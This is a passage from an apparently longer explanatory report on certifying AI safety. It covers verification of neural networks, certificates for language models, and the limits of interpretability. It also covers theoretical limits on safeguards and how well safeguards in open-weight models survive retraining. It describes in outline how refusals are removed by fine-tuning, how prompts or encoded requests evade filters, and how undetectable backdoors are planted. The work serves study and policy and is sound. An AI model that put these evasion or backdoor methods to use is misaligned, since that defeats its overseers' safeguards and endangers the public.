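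| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The same label after small changes to one pixel or to all of them |

The largest network here is far smaller than leading language models, which have billions or trillions of parameters. The vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, were shrunk to two or three layers to make verification feasible. The proofs are also narrow in scope. Each proof about VGG-16 covers one picture and small changes to its pixels. No proof shows that the network recognizes every cat, because nobody can define the set of all cat pictures.

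Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. In one set of networks for small photographs, a typical network labeled 84 percent of the pictures correctly. The verifier could prove for 66 percent of the pictures that the label was correct and would stay correct if each pixel value changed by up to 2/255, which people would hardly notice. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 labeled 57 percent correctly, and the verifier could prove that 35 percent would stay correct under those changes.

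The sentence classifiers are the closest thing in the competition to a chatbot safeguard. One of them detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A larger language model first turns the sentence into 30 numbers, which the tiny classifier then uses to decide. The proof covers only the classifier, and only for numbers within a set range. A new paraphrase might fall outside that range, and the larger model could turn an odd sentence into misleading numbers.

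Verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One made 94 such errors, and the winner made one. A certifier therefore shouldn't rely on a tool's verdict alone. Ladner and colleagues eventually want each tool to produce a proof that others can check, which would let a certifier rely on a small checking program instead of a large, complicated verifier. Rounding is another problem, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic but computers round numbers.

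### What a safe radius means for words

Another method works for networks too large to verify directly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and asks the network to label them all. It then outputs the most common label. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the leading label has a probability of at least pA, and every other label has a probability of at most pB. Then the output can't change as long as an attacker moves the picture by less than

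R = (s/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.9 becomes about 1.28 and 0.1 becomes about −1.28. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

This works because a small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily and the vote can't change much. The method uses only the network's outputs, so the network's size doesn't matter. But the system has to estimate the two probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee is statistical and comes with a confidence level. It also covers only the voting system, not the original network on its own.

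The radius is a distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With values scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a radius of 0.64 could change a single value by 0.64, or change each of the 150,528 values in a standard test picture by about 0.0017, which is less than half of one brightness step. The certificate is therefore useful against someone who secretly adjusts pixels, but not against someone who substitutes a different picture.

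A small change is hard to define for text. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and researchers can define a small change as one that stays within a set radius of those numbers. But an attacker types words, which can't change the numbers by arbitrarily small amounts. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used changes of 0.001 to 0.002 in each number, only 3 to 7 percent of the change needed to reach the nearest other token. A certificate with that radius therefore covers no sentence a user could type except the original one.

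A larger radius would help only up to a point, because distance between embeddings is a poor measure of meaning. Adding "not" can reverse a request with one token, while translating it into French changes every word and leaves the request the same.

Counting edits makes more sense for text. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues defend against an attacker who adds a string of nonsense to the end of a harmful request. Their system deletes one token from the end, then two, and so on up to a limit d, and runs a safety filter on every version. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of the shortened versions is the original request, so if the filter catches that request by itself, the system must also catch it with any added ending of up to d tokens. The proof covers a method attackers actually use, but it doesn't cover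 rephrasing the request, and every extra check is another chance to block a harmless prompt.

### Certificates for language models

The most ambitious guarantee so far holds for every possible prompt, but it guarantees only that the system stays on topic. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical question-answering system built from Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, and a much smaller "guide" model trained on medical text. The guide doesn't receive the user's prompt, so an attacker can't use the prompt to manipulate it.

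The large model drafts a reply y to a prompt x. The system then compares the probability L(y|x) that the large model gave this reply with the probability G(y) that the guide gives it. It releases the reply only if

L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)

where N is the reply's length in tokens and k sets how strict the rule is. If the draft doesn't pass, the system tries again, up to T times, and then declines to answer. Since no reply can get out without meeting this condition, the chance of releasing y is at most

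T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

whatever the prompt. As an invented example, suppose the guide gives a 20-token tip on tax fraud a probability of 10⁻³⁰. With k = 2 and a single attempt, no prompt can get the system to produce that exact tip with a probability above about 10⁻¹⁸.

The researchers then chose an upper limit for the replies in a sample of off-topic text and measured how it affected the large model's score on a medical benchmark. The model scored 73.4 percent without any restriction, 66.7 percent with a limit of 10⁻⁵, and 47.7 percent with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

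The first limit applies to each forbidden reply separately, so it doesn't guarantee that at most one answer in 100,000 will be off topic. There are countless ways to phrase advice on tax fraud, and if 100,000 different replies each had a probability of 10⁻⁵, the system would always produce one of them. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compute the sum over all forbidden replies or even list them, which is why they used a sample.

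Staying on topic is also a much simpler property than being safe. The guide isn't given the question, so in their example it would accept "once a year" both as an answer about tax returns and as an answer about how often to shower. They expect it usually couldn't distinguish two similar sentences with opposite meanings. A system with this certificate could still give a patient the wrong dose.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's reply to a single prompt will be acceptable. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so its possible replies form a tree. The program explores the most probable branches first, and an automatic checker judges each finished reply. If the acceptable replies found so far account for 70 percent of the total probability and the bad ones for 20 percent, the true chance of an acceptable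 reply is between 70 and 80 percent. These bounds need no confidence level because the program reads the probabilities directly from the model.

The method was tested on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each task and added instructions meant to provoke bad behavior. For insecure computer code, it certified Llama-3.3-70B as risky on 155 prompts and safe on 25, and left the other 120 undecided. "Risky" means that more than 10 percent of replies would break the rule, and "safe" means that at most 10 percent would, which is a very lenient standard. Replies were limited to 32 tokens, or about two sentences, and the tree grows quickly with reply length.

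This method is better at proving that a model is dangerous than at proving that it's safe. This imbalance is greater in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), which steers the search towards harmful replies and adds up their probabilities. The total is a guaranteed minimum for the chance of harm, so even a very low total can't show that the model is safe. A regulator might still value such a result. If a developer claims a failure rate of one in a million on some prompt, a proof that the rate is at least one in a thousand disproves the claim.

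The methods of Wadhwa et al. and Nazeri et al. both need a checker to decide which replies are bad. For toxic language, *BEAVER* uses a classifier called Detoxify and counts a score of 0.5 or more as a violation. The proof is then exact about the checker's verdicts, which only approximate the property people care about. If the checker misses polite instructions for making a poison, the certificate counts them as acceptable.

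### Can researchers explain a model well enough to prove things about it?

Stanovsky and colleagues believe that reliable approval before release would need major breakthroughs in interpretability. If researchers knew which mechanism inside a model produced a behavior, they might be able to prove something about that mechanism without analyzing the rest of the model.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. They looked at attention heads, which determine which earlier words the model draws on. Other researchers had given two of these heads the same label because both seemed to detect repeated names. Zhang and colleagues could prove that one head kept its main target in all 60 test sentences under changes to the embeddings even smaller than those discussed above, but they could prove this for the other head in only one sentence.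 An explanation that fits a set of examples may therefore not hold when those examples change even very slightly. Their results for the whole model are not complete proofs, because they also rely on an error estimate from sampling, with a safety margin added.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes the more radical approach of replacing part of the model with something simple enough to verify. It replaces a GPT-2 mechanism for handling quotation marks with a short program, and proves that the result behaves correctly on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. The paper states that this does not verify the original GPT-2. Repeating the process for every mechanism in a frontier model would amount to writing a new model.

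Reading a model's chain of thought doesn't provide a guarantee either, although it looks like an easier way to understand the model. Wadhwa and colleagues examined cases in which a reasoning model had drafted secure code in its chain of thought. The final answer was still certifiably risky in 22 percent of these cases for one model and 49 percent for another.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from trying to explain networks completely. The team had found this hard to achieve, and now prefers work that could improve safety within 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. Certifiers can therefore use interpretability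 as supporting evidence, for example on whether a model recognized a test, but a certification scheme that depends on a complete explanation would probably have to wait a long time.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and the problem of defining harm

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues look for a way around this difficulty. They would leave the AI system unexplained and prove things about the effects of what it does. In outline, it would work like this:

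1. Experts, probably with help from AI, write the world model and include how uncertain its predictions are.
2. They write a specification of which outcomes are unacceptable and how likely those outcomes may be.
3. The AI system proposes a plan or a controller, together with a proof that it meets the specification.
4. A verifier checks the proof, and people use the plan only if it passes.

Nobody has to trust the AI system here, because a bad plan wouldn't have a valid proof. A power grid is a good candidate for this approach because physics provides the world model and the specification can limit the load on each line. The power grid problems in the verification competition are a modest version of this. They test whether a neural network's proposed settings could break such limits by more than a small amount.

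The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as its first director. The programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks the actions of other AI systems in a particular field. It looked for applications in fields such as energy networks, supply chains and clinical trials, where specialists already have mathematical models and can often agree on what counts as failure.

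Critics doubt that the method can extend to the dangers that motivated it. Dickson (2024) points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols, while harm occurs in the physical world. Proving that a chatbot's answer won't help someone make a biological weapon would require a world model that predicts what the reader already knows, what they can buy, and whether their laboratory work will succeed. Nobody has such a model or seems close to building one.

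The specification may be even harder to write. For Lantern, the invented model that finds software flaws, it has to account for who owns the target, which the model's output doesn't show. A simpler rule, such as a ban on writing working attack code, would be easier to check but would also stop security teams from testing their own systems. ACAS Xu's advice depends on only five numbers, yet one of the ten properties written for it turned out not to describe what the researchers wanted.

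Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be perfect. It can assume the worst wherever experts are unsure, and a monitor can switch to a simple backup controller if the world stops behaving as the model predicted. Every safety claim rests on assumptions about the world, and writing them down lets other people criticize them. This reply is strong for power grids but much weaker for a general chatbot, because a chatbot that assumed the worst about every reader would refuse to explain most of chemistry.

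### Which guarantees does theory rule out?

Some limits don't depend on how good verifiers become. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Wolf, Wies and colleagues treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved one. If training makes the bad part very unlikely but doesn't remove it, a long enough prompt can bring it back. In a simplified version, each sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds in favor of the bad part by a factor r, so that after n sentences

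new odds = old odds × rⁿ

If the starting odds are one in a million and each sentence multiplies them by ten, six sentences make them even. Reducing the starting odds to one in a trillion only raises the number of sentences needed to 12. The theorem assumes that the two parts are different enough for a prompt to favor one over the other, and that the attacker can write as much as necessary. It might not apply to a service that accepts only short prompts, or to a model that lacks the bad part.

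Filters on a model's answers have a different weakness. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) shows that no program can always decide correctly whether a text has a forbidden meaning if the text can be any computer program. A user could also ask for an encoded answer that the filter can't read, or split a forbidden task into harmless questions and combine the answers. These attacks require a model that can follow the encoding instructions and a user who can reassemble the result. A filter could block encoded answers by rejecting everything it doesn't understand, but this would cause many refusals. It also wouldn't stop a user who splits up the task, because each question is harmless and should be answered.

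*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove a limit on filters that read prompts. An attacker can hide a harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The result depends on standard cryptographic assumptions and on the filter having less computing power than the model. The second condition is realistic because developers prefer small filters, which are cheaper to run. The theorem wouldn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but such a filter might double the cost of every answer.

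The most troubling result for a certifier is that a dishonest developer can hide a backdoor in a model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes how someone who trains a classifier can build in a way to change its output using a secret key. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to break a digital signature scheme to find an input that triggers the change. For some simple types of network, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights. The theorem applies to testers with realistic computing power, so an exhaustive verifier could still find the backdoor in principle, though the search might take longer than a human lifetime. A certifier who can't trust the developer would need to oversee the training as well as test the finished model.

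None of this rules out a guarantee for a system that accepts short inputs, picks its answers from an approved list, and comes from a supervised training run. But people buy frontier models because these models accept almost any request and can answer in almost any form.

### What cheap proofs change

Proofs have become much easier to write. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Nobody had to read every line or trust the AI that wrote them. A regulator would like the same arrangement, in which the developer writes the proof and the regulator runs a checker.

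A better prover doesn't solve the problem of stating what to prove. The Riemann hypothesis has been an exact statement since 1859, but there is no comparable statement of what it means for a model not to help a terrorist. A prover also can't prove a false claim, such as that no prompt gets past safeguards that testers have already bypassed.

Making proofs easier to produce should help much more with the ordinary software around a model. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, met its specification. The proof took around 20 person-years, which is why few companies have done anything similar. AI may now drastically reduce that work. Over two months, two researchers had Anthropic's coding agent write Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 verification competition. It solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than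 the winner, and doesn't appear in the organizers' list of tools that gave wrong answers.

For Lantern's chat service, a developer could try to prove that no request reaches the model before the account check, that every answer passes through the filter, and that no other program on the server can read the weights. These are precise statements about code that people wrote. The filter itself is a neural network, so the developer would still have to test how well it detects attacks.

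In Anthropic's four hacking incidents, trying to prove that the test environment had no route to the internet could have exposed the configuration mistake before any model started work, provided the proof covered the actual configuration and not just the intended one. It wouldn't have helped in the AI Security Institute's test, where the testers deliberately allowed internet access.

Amo Alonso and Pavone argue more broadly for working on a model's surroundings. They point out that engineers never fully described a jet engine in mathematics. Instead, they measured a few important quantities while it ran and corrected them through feedback. The same idea suits an AI agent when the important quantities are easy to measure, such as how much money it spends, which files it changes, or which computers it contacts. A developer could prove that the agent can't exceed set limits on these, even if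 the model behind it misbehaves. No such limit exists for an answer that a person reads and then acts on somewhere else.

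## Can a certificate survive when anyone can retrain the model?

A spending limit or an account check protects people only while somebody keeps it running. The developer of a hosted service can do that, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, the people who download them decide which of these controls to use. They can also retrain the model, and the safeguards trained into open-weight models rarely survive determined retraining. A certificate can still be accurate for the exact copy that the certifier examined, but it has to be a claim about what anyone can get the model to do if it is to cover people who want to misuse it.

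### Why a safeguard belongs to one set of weights

Developers train a model by showing it examples, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce that error. Each step replaces the weights w with

w − η × g

where g is the direction in which the error grows fastest and η is a small step size. Refusal training uses the same procedure, with examples of requests that the model should turn down. The result is a slightly different list of numbers, and anyone who has the list can continue the procedure with other examples.

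Retraining takes little effort because the model already has its abilities. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" and rarely changes the underlying capabilities. If a refusal is only a wrapper, someone can remove it without teaching the model anything new.

Users can also weaken a safeguard by accident. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records might make the model refuse less often. The hospital can check that it downloaded the certified version if the certificate includes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's file. Changing any number in the file changes the code, so after fine-tuning the code no longer matches and the hospital needs a new certificate.

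### How much retraining do safeguards survive?

Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard from a model when you have its weights. Researchers often measure it in fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reports that ordinary refusal training fails after a handful of steps.

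"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" introduced a sturdier method called TAR. During training, the researchers simulated attacks of 64 steps each and adjusted the weights so that the attacks would make little progress. They used TAR to restrict what Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, knew about three dangerous subjects. Then they attacked the modified model in up to 26 ways, usually for 500 steps, and tested it with multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25 percent.

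| Subject | Score of the original model | Score with TAR, after retraining (average) | General knowledge, original model | General knowledge with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

The original model scored 45.5 points above guessing in biosecurity, and the retrained TAR model scored only about 10 points above guessing. But TAR lowered general knowledge scores by almost 11 points on average, which is a large loss for a commercial developer to accept. TAR did much less to protect refusals. After retraining, jailbreak tests succeeded 64 percent of the time on the TAR model, compared with 73 percent on the ordinary model.

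These results are averages over many attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works, so a certifier would have to report the worst result. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR held up unevenly against some kinds of retraining that differed from their simulated attacks.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined claims of this kind a few months later in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and cautioned against relying on such methods in their current state. They found that small, ordinary changes in how they ran a test could make the same safeguard look durable or nearly useless. They recommended that researchers limit their claims to narrowly defined attackers.

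In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey of 16 unsolved problems, Casper et al. (2025) observe that researchers who propose a defense often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. But even the best defenses last only several hundred steps when other teams attack them. This large gap is a good reason to want a certificate from someone other than the developer.

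The broadest comparison, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B hardened with published defenses, one of them TAR. It used nine types of tampering, with 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, and counted only results in which the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general test. Each model was vulnerable to at least one attack, with a worst result above 0.74 on a scale from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a specific and convincing harmful answer).

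That score measures how compliant and convincing an answer is, not whether the instructions would work. Small models may lack the knowledge to help anyone do serious damage, even when they comply with every request. So the study is strong evidence that refusals don't last, but it doesn't show how dangerous the models are without them.

### When a guarantee becomes a claim about capability

Suppose a certifier wants to vouch for an open-weight model M against anyone with a budget of B. The guarantee would have to be:

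- For every change to M that costs at most B, the changed model performs below t on the harmful task.

Elicitation includes fine-tuning, so to deny that M has the capability, a tester would have to show:

- No method of elicitation that costs at most B gets M to performance t.

If the changes in the first statement include new prompts and tools, which an attacker can add very easily, the two statements are the same. The behavioral and capability-based approaches therefore become the same for open weights. A certifier who wants to cover hostile users has to run a capability test, which means facing the difficulty of proving that something can't be done. The approaches stay separate for a hosted service, because customers can type whatever they like but can't change the weights.

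Lantern's chat service might qualify for a certificate because of its filter and account check. The published weights couldn't qualify for one that covers an attacker with $50,000, however well the company had trained the model to refuse, because testers brought out the dangerous capability for less than that without any retraining.

Money, skill and access to good training data are better measures of the budget than the number of fine-tuning steps, because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. Skill may become less of an obstacle, however. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that once an attacker has an AI model to help with the engineering, tamper resistance is mostly a matter of raising the attacker's costs.

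A certificate can assume that an attacker has a limited budget for retraining the model. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that an attacker won't spend a large fraction of what the model cost to train, since the attacker could instead train one without safeguards. The budget can be capped even lower if another open model already offers the same dangerous help, because making the new model harder to misuse than the existing one would protect hardly anybody.

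Time is a harder problem because copies of published weights remain after their certificate expires, whereas a developer can switch off a hosted service. If the cost of undoing a safeguard starts at $1 million and halves every year, it falls to $125,000 after three years. A certifier would have to set the budget for the whole period in which the capability could do serious harm, and predicting costs that far ahead is mostly guesswork.

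### Testing the worst case before release

OpenAI took roughly this approach in August 2025 when deciding whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that an attacker could remove the model's refusals, and they retrained it themselves to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, could collect specialized data, and had a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

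Retraining cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, with little or no loss of general ability. In biology, the retrained model scored below OpenAI's o3, a closed model, on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and about level with o3 on tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In cybersecurity, retraining hardly helped, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. After these tests, OpenAI released the weights.

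This is close to what a certificate for open weights would require: a stated attacker, a stated budget, and a measurement of capability with the safeguards removed. But the developer was testing its own product, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools fairly simple, so they may have missed some of what the model could do. Few other developers had published anything comparable. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading developers of open-weight models were rigorously testing them with the safeguards removed. The results for gpt-oss also provide no reassurance about the stronger open models that followed.

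The decision to release rested partly on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already download. Models such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 already did nearly as well on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues warn that developers should also consider absolute risk, because small increases can add up. If each new open model were 5 percent more capable than the best one before it, a certifier who made only that comparison would see a minor increase each time and approve every release, but ten releases would raise capability by 63 percent.

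### Can a developer leave the capability out?

A developer could try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some, they first removed documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. In another version, a classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored harmless ones. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of documents. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation required, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

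The researchers then retrained the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with earlier safeguards. But one attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost a little over $100 at typical rental prices.

Good data may be the greater obstacle. The researchers used a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, which, together with related material, had cost more than $200,000 to produce. Real hazardous text might be harder to obtain, though nobody knows how much an attacker would need.

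Filtering yields a lasting safeguard because the model lacks the knowledge. A certificate for that safeguard would again be a claim about capability, so filtering is not a counterexample to the convergence. Several researchers have argued that a model's resistance to many different kinds of retraining is strong evidence that it lacks an ability and isn't just suppressing it. Developers could use that evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

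An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions about biological threats. A second safeguard, circuit breaking, mostly prevented this by disrupting a model's internal processing of dangerous text. No combination of defenses they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

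This weakness matters more in a stronger model. Someone who already has the passage could simply read it, so a weak model adds little, but a strong one might connect hundreds of papers and find the mistake in a failed experiment. The budget in a certificate therefore has to include documents and search tools as well as retraining. The developer of a closed model could put the same weakness to use by keeping the hazardous material in a separate database and opening it only to vetted users.

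Filtering also seems to work much better against some dangers than others. It can remove specific facts that appear in a small share of documents. It has not reliably stopped models from producing toxic text, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because writing insults or agreeing to a harmful request takes no precise knowledge. Filtering probably wouldn't work well against hacking either, since finding a software flaw takes much the same skills as fixing it. A developer could hardly filter out what makes Lantern dangerous and still have a model worth selling to security teams.

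Removing only part of the relevant training data may achieve very little. OpenAI cut several sets of biology-related training data for gpt-oss by about half, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without that cut. The stricter filtering in *Deep Ignorance* worked much better, but it was tested on models far below the frontier, and a larger model might infer some of the missing facts from what it does know. The people who built the filter also designed the attacks on it. Outside tests have often been harsher than inventors' own, so the 10,000-step figure needs an independent check before a certifier relies on it.

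### Who answers for a modified model?

A law that applies to a model also has to determine who is responsible after someone modifies the model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the rough rule is that a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third as much computation as the original training. The retraining in *Deep Ignorance* took about 1/1,800 as much, so an attacker could use about 600 times more computation than that without becoming a provider under this rule.

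The high threshold makes sense for the many small companies that adapt a model to their own needs. But computation is a poor proxy for a change in behavior, just as it is for capability, and hardly anyone who removes a safeguard will use enough computation to cross the threshold.

Most of the responsibility therefore stays with the original developer. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code also calls for safeguards that withstand fine-tuning attacks as well as jailbreaks, taking into account how the developer releases the model. A developer that publishes weights could hardly meet that standard with refusal training alone, so it would have to show that the model isn't dangerous without its refusals.

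California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, made the original developer's responsibility more explicit. For models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, it would have required developers to guard against disasters involving modified copies as well as the original. Someone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning would have become the developer of a new model, with duties of their own.

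In effect, the bill set the budget B at about $10 million and required the original developer to consider every modification that cost less. Opponents argued that this would make it too risky to publish weights at all. Newsom, however, objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost without considering how risky their use was. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no comparable duty for modified copies.

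Even without such a law, a developer might be liable. Tamirisa and colleagues note that American tort law requires reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, which could include harm from a model that people can easily customize for misuse. After so many published tests, a developer could hardly call the loss of refusals unforeseeable. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes the opposite, a legal safe harbor for open weights.

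### Can governments restrict published weights?

Governments can control a hosted model by ordering its developer to cut off access, as the Fable episode showed. They have much less control over model weights that people have already copied. American export rules generally don't cover technology that anyone can freely download. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on the weights of certain advanced closed models. *The open weight paradox*, a post on LessWrong, describes how the rule excluded published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

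The dispute returned in 2026, when some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation from American ones. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a public letter warning against broad restrictions. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed late and Anthropic didn't sign.

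Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of their weights once they publish them. The most obvious chokepoint is the developer before publication. Companies that host models for others are another, though anyone with enough chips can run the models themselves. Just Security adds that controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

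In the United States, a licensing rule for weights would also have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the closest precedent, from the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued because the government required a license to publish his encryption program. A district court held that source code, the text programmers write, is speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 but didn't extend its ruling to object code, the version machines run. The appeals court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case, so the panel's ruling isn't binding.

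*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Mark and Scher favor restricting dangerous models, but comparing weights to object code is reasonable, since weights are numbers that a machine runs and a person can barely interpret. But researchers also publish weights so that colleagues can study them. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the question unsettled and recommends building speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

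Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a license even if weights are speech, as long as it has procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a short deadline for decisions, prompt court review, and the burden of proof on the censor. A secret standard like the one behind the Fable order would fit badly with those requirements. Mark and Scher also believe that agencies would need new authority from Congress. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, likewise thinks a series of the Court's rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

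Behavioral certificates might also face a First Amendment challenge. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that what an AI model writes is speech, and that the government shouldn't decide which outputs it may give. If courts agree, they could see an official test of whether a model's answers are acceptable as a judgment about content. A test of whether a retrained model can break into a computer looks more like a judgment about what a tool does. For open weights, the capability-based rule may be easier both to verify and to defend in court.

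### The case for publishing weights

Any restriction on open models has to be weighed against their considerable benefits. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes open models as the "lifeblood" of open research and credits them with greater transparency, wider outside testing, and less market concentration. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. A government order to a developer can't switch off the copies that security teams already have. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely.

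Open weights make parts of certification easier. An outside certifier can examine the exact model, run any number of tests, and publish results that others can repeat, all without the developer's permission. The retraining studies on Llama and the proofs about language models relied on this access. A user who keeps the certified copy unchanged may therefore get a better-supported certificate for an open model than for a closed one.

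Restrictions in one country may also just send users elsewhere. Another article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open models would shift the world's users toward Chinese ones, which the Manhattan Institute already considers the global default. This is a serious objection to a national ban but a weaker objection to testing models before release, unless the tests are slow or expensive enough to drive developers away.

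Hossain and colleagues say open models lag closed ones by only several months, and in 2025 O'Brien and colleagues cited estimates of six to twelve months. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel put the performance gap at about 15 percent. If the lag is six months, a rule limited to closed models keeps a new capability from the public for only about six months. That delay can be valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems.

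Few participants in this debate want either a ban or a complete exemption. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls for mandatory federal rules based on capability, but not for "open-weights policy by another name". He says most open models compete on cost, control and speed, so rules for the frontier wouldn't affect them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea but wants developers of open models to reduce foreseeable risks like everyone else.

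*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes basing a model's degree of openness on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. A developer might first host the model, then share the weights with vetted researchers who try to retrain it for harmful uses, and publish them only if the model's harmful capabilities stay below a fixed limit. This would delay some harmless releases by weeks or months. The delay seems worth it for a model near a dangerous threshold, because the developer can't take the weights back once they are published.

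## When has certifying a product worked, and when has it failed?

The US government has certified aircraft designs since 1927, when it issued its first type certificate. Flying with a large airline is now very safe, partly because of certification. But certified aircraft, cars and breast implants have also harmed many people. In the three best-known failures, the certifier had examined something different from what reached the public.

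| Product | Subject of the certificate | Main evidence | Who checks | When the product changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The design, then the factory and each plane | Failure analysis, ground tests and flight tests | The aviation authority, which delegates much of the work to the maker | The maker applies to amend the approval |
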